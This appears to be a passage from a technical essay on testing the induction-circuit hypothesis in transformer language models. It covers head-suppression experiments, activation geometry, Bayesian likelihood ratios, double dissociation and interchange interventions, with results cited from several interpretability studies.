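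The team also replaced the outputs of all heads with the predictions and measured the loss. In GPT-2 small, the loss rose by 9.19 nats on repeated random tokens and fell by 0.82 nats on the control. In Gemma-2-2B, it rose by 14.01 nats on repeats and by 2.00 nats on the control, so the replacement did some general damage to that model.

Adler and colleagues measured geometry and suppressed heads in separate experiments. They replaced every head at once instead of only the induction circuit, and they did not report the geometry afterwards. Their deviation measures how unusual a head's output is, not whether the output points towards the next token.

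### Head spectra and missing heads

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu measured how many directions each head's output uses. The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair A B once and ending in a second A. For each head, Xu collected the outputs at the last position of every sequence and computed the effective rank of these outputs with the formula that Kulkarni and colleagues used, but with squared singular values. Xu calls this effective rank a participation ratio, but it is not the measure $D$ defined earlier.

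The induction circuit implies that this count should vary by head and position. A head that always attends to the first token writes nearly the same vector in every sequence, so its count should be close to 1. An induction head at the second A copies a different B in each sequence, so its count should be much higher there, but low at the first A. Xu measured the count only at the second A and so did not compare the two positions.

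A small model with 51 million parameters showed such a change clearly. As it learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, the count for four heads rose from about 2 to about 22. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while zeroing four others in the same layer left it at 84.7%. But all four heads are in the first layer, where no earlier head could have written a tag for them to read, so they retrieve the word without using the two-layer induction circuit.

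Xu tested that circuit more directly in three models that use about a billion parameters per token. The table gives the share of sequences for which the model's top prediction was B, with the number of zeroed heads in brackets.

| Model | Intact | Without induction heads | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% (3) | 0.00% (8) | 4.40% |
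| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% (3) | 0.00% (9) | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% (4) | 0.30% (8) | 1.30% |

Both kinds of head appear necessary, as the circuit requires. But in OLMo and OLMoE the two sets of heads overlap, so their results are not independent. The intact models also had low accuracy, so it could not fall much.

The random controls are less convincing than they look. Xu reports the same control values for both kinds of head, although the two sets differ in size and layers, so one of the controls probably doesn't closely match its set. The results also depended heavily on which random heads were chosen. With a larger set of heads in Pythia 1B, eight further random draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%. Removing some heads evidently makes this model much better at the task, but Xu's additional controls did not identify why.

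Repeating a whole block exactly should give a more stable baseline than repeating a single pair. GPT-2 small's loss on the second copy of a 128-token block corresponds to a probability of about 81% for the correct token.

The spectral measure also misses many induction heads. In Pythia 410M, Xu found 11 heads that attended strongly to the expected position, and zeroing all of them reduced accuracy from 3.7% to zero. Only three of the 11 ranked among the top 30 by spectrum.

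Selecting heads by their attention patterns can also miss some that matter. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed the three larger models through training and found that, of the heads in either the early or the final induction circuit, only about a third were in both. Some early induction heads came to attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it, so selecting by induction score alone would leave them out, even though they were still necessary for the model to continue the pattern.

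Both of these studies measured head geometry and suppressed heads. But they evaluated the suppression by its effect on accuracy, so neither tested whether it removes the predicted difference between activations in the two copies.

### Position and content in the weights

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, looked for induction heads without running the model on any text. The method applies to models with rotary position encoding, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. As a result, the attention score depends on the distance $\Delta$ between two tokens as well as their content. Bento measures how much the distance can matter as

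$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal D} \frac{\lVert W_Q^\top (R(\Delta) - I) W_K\rVert^2}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K\rVert^2}, \qquad \mathcal D = \{1, 2, 4, 8, \dots\},$$

where $R(\Delta)$ is the rotation for that distance and the distances go up to the length of the model's context. If $\rho$ is zero, none of these distances affects the attention score.

An induction head should have a low $\rho$, because it has to find a matching tag whether the tag is ten or a thousand tokens back. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between $\rho$ and the induction score ranged from -0.55 to -0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were among the 7% of heads with the lowest $\rho$ in TinyLlama-1.1B, but only among the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B.

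Bento concludes that a low $\rho$ is necessary for induction but not sufficient. The correlation supports only the claim that strong induction heads tend to have low values. Many other heads that match content should have low values too. If the circuit is right, previous-token heads should have a high $\rho$ because they have to pick out the token exactly one place back, but Bento does not report their scores.

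This measures the geometry of weights, not activations, and the study suppressed no heads. The measure could still help choose controls. Heads with a low $\rho$ and a low induction score probably match content for some other purpose, so suppressing them would be a stricter control than suppressing random heads.

### What copying does to the path

The next-token score measures each position separately, but the induction circuit should also affect the path from one activation to the next. Hosseini and colleagues found that ordinary text produced straighter paths than shuffled text in the middle layers of Gemma-2-27B. Shuffling destroys grammar and meaning as well as repeated phrases, so the result does not isolate the effect of induction.

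Hosseini and colleagues tested more directly whether the model relies on copying, using random walks on a six-by-six grid of words. Near the end of a text of up to 1,024 tokens, they inserted a five-word walk that was either new or had appeared once near the beginning. The earlier appearance made no detectable difference to the path's curvature and very little difference to the model's predictions. They take this as a sign that the model uses a learned representation of the grid and does not rely only on copying.

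The comparison is not sensitive enough to support much of that conclusion. The grid has 120 steps, counting each direction separately, so a walk of about 1,000 tokens contains each step about eight times. An induction head could copy these steps even if the whole five-word walk was new, and one more occurrence would add little. The team's score also combined all neighbours of the current word, so a shift from one neighbour to another would not affect it.

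The effect of copying on curvature depends on where the head writes. Suppose that each activation contains the current token's vector, the preceding token's vector with weight $a$, and, in the second copy, the next token's vector with weight $b$. If $q_k$ is the average dot product between activations $k$ positions apart, the typical angle $c$ between successive steps satisfies

$$\cos c \approx \frac{2q_1 - q_2 - q_0}{2(q_0 - q_1)} .$$

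The table gives the result of an original calculation for $a = b = 0.5$ and random token vectors at right angles to one another.

| How the heads write | First copy | Second copy | Second copy without induction heads | Both copies without previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags and copied tokens reuse the input vectors | 100° | 76° | 100° | 120° |
| Tags reuse the input vectors, copied tokens use separate directions | 100° | 104° | 100° | 120° |
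| Both use separate directions | 120° | 120° | 120° | 120° |

The circuit can make the path straighter, slightly more curved, or leave it unchanged. It straightens the path when it writes the copied token in the same directions that represent that token as input at the next position, because each activation then already resembles the one that follows. A researcher has to calculate how much these directions overlap from the heads' weights before treating straightening as a prediction of the circuit hypothesis.

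Repeated sequences could also test the more general claim that curvature is related to a model's uncertainty about the next token. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* measured curvature as the average of the last three angles in a path, and uncertainty as the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the correlation was positive but peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in uncertainty.

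In Pythia-2.8B, this link became much stronger at around 0.7% of training, or about 2 billion tokens. Adler and colleagues cite earlier evidence that induction heads form in Pythia models at roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens. The timing suggests that the two may be related, but each checkpoint in the study of curvature was about ten times further into training than the one before, and many other abilities develop in so wide a window.

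In the same study, the researchers then changed single activations in a middle layer. They tried 300 changes per token, each a fifth as long as the path's next step. The resulting changes in curvature and uncertainty were related when the researchers moved the activation along directions in which the path had recently moved, but not when they moved it in random directions or along the main directions of variation in the whole dataset.

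This supports the idea that something in the path's recent directions plays a causal role, but it may not be the curvature. The difference between two successive activations contains information about the tokens at those positions, so adding a vector along that difference can both bend the path and strengthen or weaken the model's record of recent tokens, including the tags that induction heads use.

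In the second copy of a random block, a working induction circuit makes the model far more certain of the next token. If activation paths generally straighten as certainty rises, they should be straighter in the second copy than in the first. If copied tokens use separate directions, the paths should become less straight or stay the same. Suppressing induction heads would show whether certainty and straightness can change independently. The experiments with grid walks and single activations described here measured or altered geometry, but did not suppress induction heads or layers.

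### An experiment to complete the test

GPT-2 small is a good model to start with because it copies repeated blocks almost perfectly and its induction heads are well known. A researcher could draw 500 blocks of 128 different tokens from a pool of 500 common ones and show the model each block twice. Each sequence in a second set would contain two unrelated blocks of 128 tokens. Any difference between the halves of these unrepeated sequences comes from position in the text, not repetition.

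The researcher should choose the heads in advance, using separate sequences. The five best-known induction heads are not enough, since other heads also contribute to the copying. The researcher could add every head with a clearly raised induction score, then repeat the experiment with heads found by other causal tests. The previous-token group should include every previous-token head in the layers before the last induction head.

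For induction heads, the best replacement is their average output over the first copy of each sequence, which is close to their output when they have nothing to copy. An average over both copies would include some of the copying the experiment is meant to remove. For previous-token heads, a single average over all positions removes the previous-token tags. The researcher could repeat both suppressions using outputs from unrelated random blocks instead of averages.

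The main measurement is the next-token score after every layer. In GPT-2 small, it should stay near zero up to layer 4 and rise in the second copy from layer 5 on, where the strongest induction heads begin. In the middle layers, the model's readout can miss information that later layers have not yet converted into output form. Adler and colleagues correct for this by estimating how a vector added at one layer typically affects the last layer. They found that the plain and corrected readouts gave broadly the same result by layer 9. The score at the last layer is the least informative because it nearly repeats the model's prediction.

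A researcher can measure tags by averaging the intact first-copy activations that follow each token. Each average would cover about 127 positions with these sequences. Half of the blocks could provide the averages, and the other half could be used to test whether activations still point towards the right average. The researcher should also measure distances between first-copy activations, and curvature if they have calculated its expected direction from the weights.

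Suppressing at least 19 random sets of heads, matched by layer and output size, would show whether damage to other heads has the same effect. To test whether the previous-token heads act through the induction heads' attention, the researcher could suppress the previous-token heads while holding that attention at its normal values. The tags would still be missing, but the induction heads would attend to the right positions, so the next-token score should largely recover. If it did not, the previous-token heads would be contributing something other than tags for matching.

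The results would count against the circuit if the next-token score rose before any proposed induction head, or fell just as much when matched heads were suppressed. A score that persisted when all known induction heads were suppressed would also count against it, though unidentified backups could explain that. The hardest result to reconcile with the circuit would be a normal score in the second copy after the tags had disappeared from both copies. In GPT-2, that result would favour the alternative mechanism in which one head copies the position of the earlier A and another attends to the position after it.

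## What a matching prediction adds to the evidence

Suppose a researcher suppresses the previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, and both the tags and the next-token score disappear as predicted. How much this supports the induction circuit hypothesis depends on how likely the result would have been if the circuit did not exist. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) includes such tests among the ways to validate a hypothesis, because someone who understands a component should be able to predict how removing it affects other components. The paper also criticizes interpretability researchers for often treating hypotheses as conclusions, and says that some convincing interpretations later turned out to be false.

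### Likelihood ratios

Let $E$ be the result, $C$ the circuit hypothesis and $R$ a rival explanation. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(R)} .$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours the circuit over the rival. The second is the prior odds, or how plausible the circuit was beforehand compared with the rival.

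In an illustrative case, the circuit and the rival start out equally plausible, and the result has a probability of 0.8 under the circuit and 0.2 under the rival. Observing the result makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of the circuit. If the probability under the rival were 0.7 instead, the odds would be only 1.14 to 1, raising the circuit's probability from 50% to 53%. The prediction succeeds in both cases, but in the second it provides very little evidence for the circuit over the rival.

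Among several rival hypotheses, the one that best predicts the result weakens the evidence most. Suppose the circuit hypothesis gives the result a probability of 0.8, and three equally plausible rivals give it 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The rivals' average is 0.33, so the likelihood ratio is 2.4. After the result, the third rival accounts for 70% of the rivals' combined probability, so the next experiment should target that one.

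### Damage, neighbouring heads and structured text

General damage is the easiest rival explanation to test, because suppressing matched random sets of heads shows how often general damage produces the signature. If none of 19 matched sets produces it, Laplace's rule gives a rough estimate of 1/21, or 5%, for its probability under general damage. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. If there are only five matched sets and none produces the signature, the estimate is 1/7, or 14%. If the signature has a probability of 0.8 under the circuit hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is about 17 with 19 controls and 5.6 with five.

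Random controls are less useful for ruling out another circuit in the same layers. For example, a head might average the last three tokens instead of copying only the previous one. In an original calculation on the eight-word ring, such a head at full strength puts 55% of the variance of the class means in the first two components, and a previous-token head at half strength puts 54% there. Skipping a layer that contains either head would lower the share to 29%, so a researcher could not use a match with that prediction to determine which head was responsible, but could do so by suppressing the two heads separately.

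The text itself can also produce a geometry. Tokens that are close together in a random walk are also close together on the graph, so almost any component that mixes recent tokens will produce some version of the ring. In an informal project that trained small transformers on different kinds of data, one model learned routes through London, Manhattan and Boston. Moving activations from one route into another strongly changed its predictions, but about four fifths of this effect was already present in the input embeddings. The model had learned which places occur together, and its layers added little to that.

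### Double dissociation and heads in series

If suppressing part A lowers measure 1 but leaves measure 2 intact, measure 1 may simply be more fragile. In a double dissociation, suppressing A lowers measure 1 more than suppressing part B does, while suppressing B lowers measure 2 more. This rules out fragility as the whole explanation, under the fairly weak assumption that more general damage always lowers both measures more. If general damage were the only cause, the results for measure 1 would mean that suppressing A does more damage, and the results for measure 2 would mean that suppressing B does. These cannot both be true, so general damage alone cannot explain the results.

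The assumption can fail, because removing random heads sometimes improves performance. A null result also needs enough data. Finding no change in Measure 2, for example, is weak evidence if the experiment could have missed a one-third drop.

The induction circuit's heads work in series, so suppressing the previous-token heads should remove both the tags and the next-token score. A double dissociation between these two measures would therefore count against the circuit hypothesis.

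A researcher can still obtain a double dissociation by holding the induction heads' attention at its normal values.

| Suppressed heads | Attention of induction heads | Tags | Next-token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Free to change | Lost | Lost |
| Previous-token heads | Held at normal values | Lost | Mostly kept |
| Induction heads | Free to change | Kept | Lost |

The circuit hypothesis predicts a double dissociation in the last two rows that disappears when attention is free to change. A rival hypothesis, in which two unrelated groups of heads each affect one measure, would predict a double dissociation whether or not attention is free to change. The researcher should measure the tags after the layer containing the last induction head. Before that layer, suppressing induction heads cannot affect the tags, so half of the prediction could not fail.

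### Predictions and later explanations

One can reasonably argue that the timing of a prediction should not matter. The probability of a result under the circuit hypothesis is the same whether the researcher derives it before or after the experiment, so the likelihood ratio is the same too. On this view, an explanation found after the experiment counts for as much as a prediction if it fits equally well.

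The argument holds when the hypothesis leaves no room for choice, but a geometric signature usually leaves some. Suppose a researcher can choose among ten independent combinations of measure and layer. Each has a 20% chance of matching the circuit hypothesis's prediction if a rival hypothesis is true, and an 80% chance if the circuit hypothesis is true. The chance of at least one match is then $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, under the rival, and a match is practically certain under the circuit hypothesis. A single match chosen afterwards therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, while one match fixed in advance gives 4.

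Someone who thinks only likelihoods matter can accept this calculation, because the relevant result is then "at least one of ten matched". Readers rarely know how many combinations the researcher tried, but they don't have to guess if the researcher makes a dated prediction or publishes all ten results.

The induction circuit is compatible with more results than most hypotheses, because the ring can weaken, stay the same or become clearer depending on values that the circuit does not determine. Neighbour mixing at full strength is less flexible because it has no adjustable values, but Arditi chose that formula only after the suppression experiment.

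### Two sets of predictions stated first

The informal project also put dated predictions in a public code repository. Its hypothesis was that a model's activations contain a feature only if predicting the next token requires it. For a model that read paths through mazes, this implied that late activations should not contain the starting cell. Before training, the researcher predicted that a classifier using the trained model's activations would beat one using an untrained model's by at most 0.10. The actual difference was 0.152, which exceeded that limit.

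The researcher then weakened the hypothesis, proposing that attention also carries information forward from fixed positions in the input, whether or not the model needs it. This produced two predictions for web-server logs. Activations should contain the size of the first request in a session, and they did, with a difference of 0.168. They should not contain a running count of large responses, but the difference was 0.291. It was still 0.220 after the researcher controlled for position in the session, which correlates with the count.

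The models were small and the features had little to do with induction, so the results are not evidence about the induction circuit. They do show that the threshold was useful, because without it the researcher could have described 0.152 as weak encoding and kept the original hypothesis. Instead, the researcher had to revise the hypothesis and make a new prediction, which turned out to be half right.

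Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, derive four numbered predictions about a different kind of geometry. They study the shape of the loss around a model's weights, not the arrangement of its activations. For one component, a head or an MLP, they measure how far the model's predictions move when its weights change by $u$:

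$$K(u) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta+u}(\cdot \mid x)\right),$$

where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Averaged over random changes of size $r$, this is roughly $A r^2 + B r^4$. The coefficient $A$ describes how steeply the loss curves upwards.

They tested the predictions on Pythia-1B, a model with 144 such components, at 154 points in its training. The task was to complete nested brackets. They had already identified 26 components as a circuit for this task through interventions, without using loss geometry. If the theory is right, the more a component matters, the harder it should be to change its weights without changing the model's predictions.

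The first prediction was that changes in $A$ would follow changes in the effect of zeroing the component. The median correlation was 0.51 after adjusting for overall loss, weight scale and training step. It was 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own zeroing effect with the median effect across the model. Most of the match therefore comes from a trend shared across the model, and the rival hypothesis that all components develop together predicts it almost as well.

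A second measure was much more specific to each component. It records how the predictions change when the component's output is scaled slightly, and these changes correlated at 0.97 with the effect of zeroing the output. The close match is not surprising, because zeroing is the extreme case of such scaling, but it does suggest that mild suppression can indicate what full suppression would do.

The other predictions fared unevenly:

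- The $r^4$ coefficient should reflect a shared trend instead of a component's own effect. It did, and at points in training where a component's own effect was larger, its coefficient tended to be slightly lower.
- For eight redundant heads in the first layer, the sum of the $A$ values should follow the sum of the individual effects but not the effect of removing all eight. The correlations were 0.71 and 0.03.
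- A measure of how two components interact should follow the extra effect of removing both. The correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 for pairs in the circuit, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

Ji and colleagues present their predictions before their results, but that order does not show what they knew when they wrote the predictions. They also predicted that one quantity would "track" another without saying how closely, so both 0.71 and 0.14 can count as successes. The maze prediction was a better test in that respect, because its threshold defined what would count as failure.

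### Accuracy and geometry from the same run

If suppressing a circuit lowers accuracy and changes the geometry as predicted, it is tempting to count two successes. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would give a combined ratio of 16. But both measurements come from the same suppressed model, and anything that goes wrong in that model can affect both. The ratio for the second result has to assume that the first has already happened:

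$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid C)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid R)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid C)}{P(E_1 \mid R)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, C)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, R)} .$$

For example, suppose general damage has only a 20% chance of lowering accuracy by the observed amount, but damage of this size has an 80% chance of changing the geometry as predicted. If the geometric change has a 90% chance under the circuit hypothesis once accuracy has fallen, the second factor is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and the combined ratio is 4.5.

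In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example of measurements that fail together. They took pairs of proposed circuits with the same number of connections or heads and checked which one better reproduced the full model's answers on new prompts. They then checked whether that circuit also scored better on a standard measure of faithfulness, which compares the full model's predicted probabilities with the circuit's when replacement activations stand in for everything outside the circuit.

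They also computed two other scores from the same runs. For circuits that automated methods had found in ordinary language models, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.5% of comparisons. This would have happened in about 3% if each score had been wrong as often as the main one and their errors had been independent. Agreement among the three was therefore weaker evidence than agreement among scores with independent errors would have been.

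A measurement that does not rely on suppressing layers would provide better evidence. A researcher could compare the heads' weights, or change the text and check whether the mixing weight falls as the formula predicts. A bug in the suppression code or an unusually large side effect of suppression would not affect either test.

### Reading a missed prediction

A failed prediction means that the circuit hypothesis, or at least one of the other assumptions behind the prediction, is wrong. The researcher also assumed, for instance, that the head copies faithfully, that later layers do not compensate, and that the suppression removes what it should.

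When a prediction fails, whether the circuit hypothesis or the added assumptions lose more credibility depends on how certain each was beforehand. Suppose the circuit hypothesis has a prior probability of 80% and there is a 50% chance that the assumptions are all true. The prediction succeeds 90% of the time if the hypothesis and the assumptions are all true, and 20% of the time otherwise. A failure then lowers the probability of the circuit hypothesis only to 69%, but that of the assumptions to 23%. Checking the assumptions first can make a failure stronger evidence against the circuit hypothesis. If the checks had raised the assumptions' probability to 95%, the same failure would have lowered the hypothesis's probability to 40%.

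Further measurements can narrow down the fault.

| Follow-up result | Most likely fault |
|---|---|
| The intact model lacks the predicted geometry | The derivation, or the claim about what the heads write |
| The suppressed heads' recorded output contains no tags | The circuit hypothesis |
| The tags disappear, but induction heads still attend to the right positions | The claimed connection between the heads |
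| The change appears right after the suppressed heads and then fades | The assumption that there is no self-repair |
| The change has the right direction but the wrong size | The estimated mixing weight |
| The change appears under mean and resample ablation but not zero ablation | The suppression method |

The suppression method deserves particular suspicion. Geng and colleagues made small and large edits to a published circuit for comparing years, then ranked the edited versions by faithfulness score. The worse of two versions scored higher in 4.4% of pairs with resample ablation and in 53.4% with zero ablation, although the circuits and the test of their behaviour were the same.

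To find out whether the replacements caused such errors, the team selected 100 persistent cases and restored some of the intact model's activations. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and the correction also held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. The same technique could help explain why a geometric prediction failed. If restoring activations unrelated to the circuit produces the predicted change, the suppression probably caused the failure.

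However, the team tried up to 50 restorations for each case and looked only for ones that corrected an error, so the result does not show how many correct rankings the same changes would make wrong. A researcher who keeps trying restorations until one makes a failed prediction succeed is again choosing the test after seeing the result. That restoration needs to be tested with a new prediction on separate texts.

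### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even a perfect test result may be consistent with several circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the tokens were and ran the circuit search three times for each model and condition. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger, so one could easily have concluded that the models copy rare and common tokens differently.

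The team found no reliable evidence of this. Connections found only for one frequency range also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core set of connections shared by most conditions gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could detect real differences, as they did in small transformers trained to copy under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another. The search seems to pick somewhat arbitrarily from many sets of connections that do the same job.

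This kind of variety does little harm to a geometric test. If all 75 circuits write the same tags, they make the same prediction, so a match supports the mechanism they share but cannot show that a particular list of connections is right. Suppressing whole heads is also too coarse to distinguish the lists, since a head can belong to two circuits that use its output differently. To test a connection, a researcher would have to replace the previous-token head's output only where the induction heads read it.

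Makou and colleagues also cite earlier work on toy models in which different explanations passed all the usual tests. The results of Geng and colleagues point to a related problem, since a search can maximise its score and still miss the better circuit. On four tasks in ordinary language models, the worse of two automatically found circuits scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. In these pairs, the two circuits often behaved almost equally well, with an average difference of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. For a task with one answer per prompt, that is three to six answers out of 300.

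Geometry is most useful when two mechanisms give similar answers but compute them at different depths. In *Phase Space Attention*, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) trained 192 small models with 2 to 16 layers to continue a repeated passage. In some models, they added to each query and key $\gamma$ times its difference from the previous token's query or key. This lets a single layer match on the preceding token, so it can perform induction without a separate previous-token head.

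Models without the modification reached about 99% accuracy, while those with $\gamma$ of at least 0.5 reached between 88% and 94%. A high score does not identify which of the two routes a model uses, though Maitra and colleagues' claim that accuracy cannot separate them is slightly too strong given these figures. A linear classifier applied to the activations after the first layer separates the routes much better. It predicted the next token correctly 76% of the time in the modified models and 0.86% of the time in the others, where chance was 0.78%.

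Suppression supported the same conclusion. Setting $\gamma$ to zero in the first layer alone lowered accuracy by 81 to 88 percentage points, while doing so in the last layer lowered it by at most 2. Changing the first layer also alters the input to every later layer, so the drop in accuracy does not prove that the whole computation happens in the first layer. Before training, the team also predicted in writing that the single-layer route would stop being available in models with more than about eight layers. It remained available in all of them, including those with 16.

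A signature can also be present without mattering much for performance. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, either alone or with inserted copying exercises of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. They used the same amount of computation with and without the exercises, which they phased out during training.

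In the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text had more heads with a positive induction score and did better on simple tasks such as choosing an item from a list. The study is therefore good evidence that more induction activity does not guarantee better performance, but only for the smaller models, where the activity increased.

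Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction head or heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads. The table gives the relative change in average score on 19 of these simple tasks.

| Parameters | Ordinary text, no induction heads | Ordinary text, no random heads | Copying exercises, no induction heads | Copying exercises, no random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | -22.6% | +17.0% | -4.9% | +7.3% |
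| 0.5 billion | -14.6% | -4.2% | -10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | -19.5% | -4.0% | -14.5% | -2.6% |

They conclude that models trained on ordinary text depend more on their induction heads. The raw drops support this at every model size. But after subtracting the effect of removing random heads, the result reverses at 0.5 billion parameters, where the extra drop is 10.4 points for the model trained on ordinary text and 14.1 for the one trained with the exercises. Removing random heads produced a 17% improvement in the smallest model, which also suggests that these measurements are noisy.

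A geometric match has the same limitation as a high induction score. It can show that heads write tags and copied tokens into the residual stream even if the model gets most of its answers another way. Measuring accuracy is therefore still necessary, although it adds little independent evidence that the mechanism is correct.

### Swapping a variable instead of removing a head

Causal abstraction is a formal framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher states the algorithm, identifies where the network stores one of its variables, and replaces that variable's value with the value from another input. The network should then give the answer that the algorithm would give after the same replacement. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. With $M$ as the network, $H$ as the algorithm and $V$ as the variable, the score over a set $Q$ of input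 pairs is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(b,s) \in Q} \mathbf{1}\left[M_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\right],$$

where $b$ is the input that the network processes and $s$ is the one that supplies the new value.

A simple version uses the induction circuit and a single text. In "A B ... C D ... A", the position of B has the tag "preceded by A", and the position of D has "preceded by C". If a researcher swaps the previous-token heads' outputs at these two positions, the induction head should attend to D, and the model should predict D instead of B.

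General damage might stop the model from predicting B, but in a block of 128 different tokens, it would rarely make the model favour D over the other 126. The likelihood ratio against general damage is therefore much higher for the swap than for a fall in accuracy. The swap would also be evidence against the alternative mechanism in GPT-2, which copies the position of the earlier A and does not use the tags.

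Removing a variable is a weaker test than swapping its value. Ji and colleagues identified 24 directions that encode which brackets are still open. Removing these directions from the components that write them lowered accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information. A swap would also test whether the model chooses the wrong bracket that the hypothesis predicts.

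Interchange interventions also have limitations. Replacing a whole activation moves other information along with the intended variable. This may have happened when swapping activations between grid and ring texts carried over an answer the model had already copied. If the researcher instead trains a method to find the right directions, the swap may work through a pathway the model does not normally use, although Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers dispute how serious this problem is. Because the score depends only on the final answer, it would also miss any tags that a late previous-token head writes but no induction head reads. A geometric test would detect those tags, but it could not show whether the model uses them.

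Researchers can combine the two methods by swapping the tags and measuring the next-token score after each layer. In GPT-2 small, the strongest induction heads begin at layer 5, so activations at the second A should turn from B's readout vector towards D's from that layer on. If the final answer changes to D but the activations start turning in an earlier layer, the swap worked through something other than the proposed induction heads.
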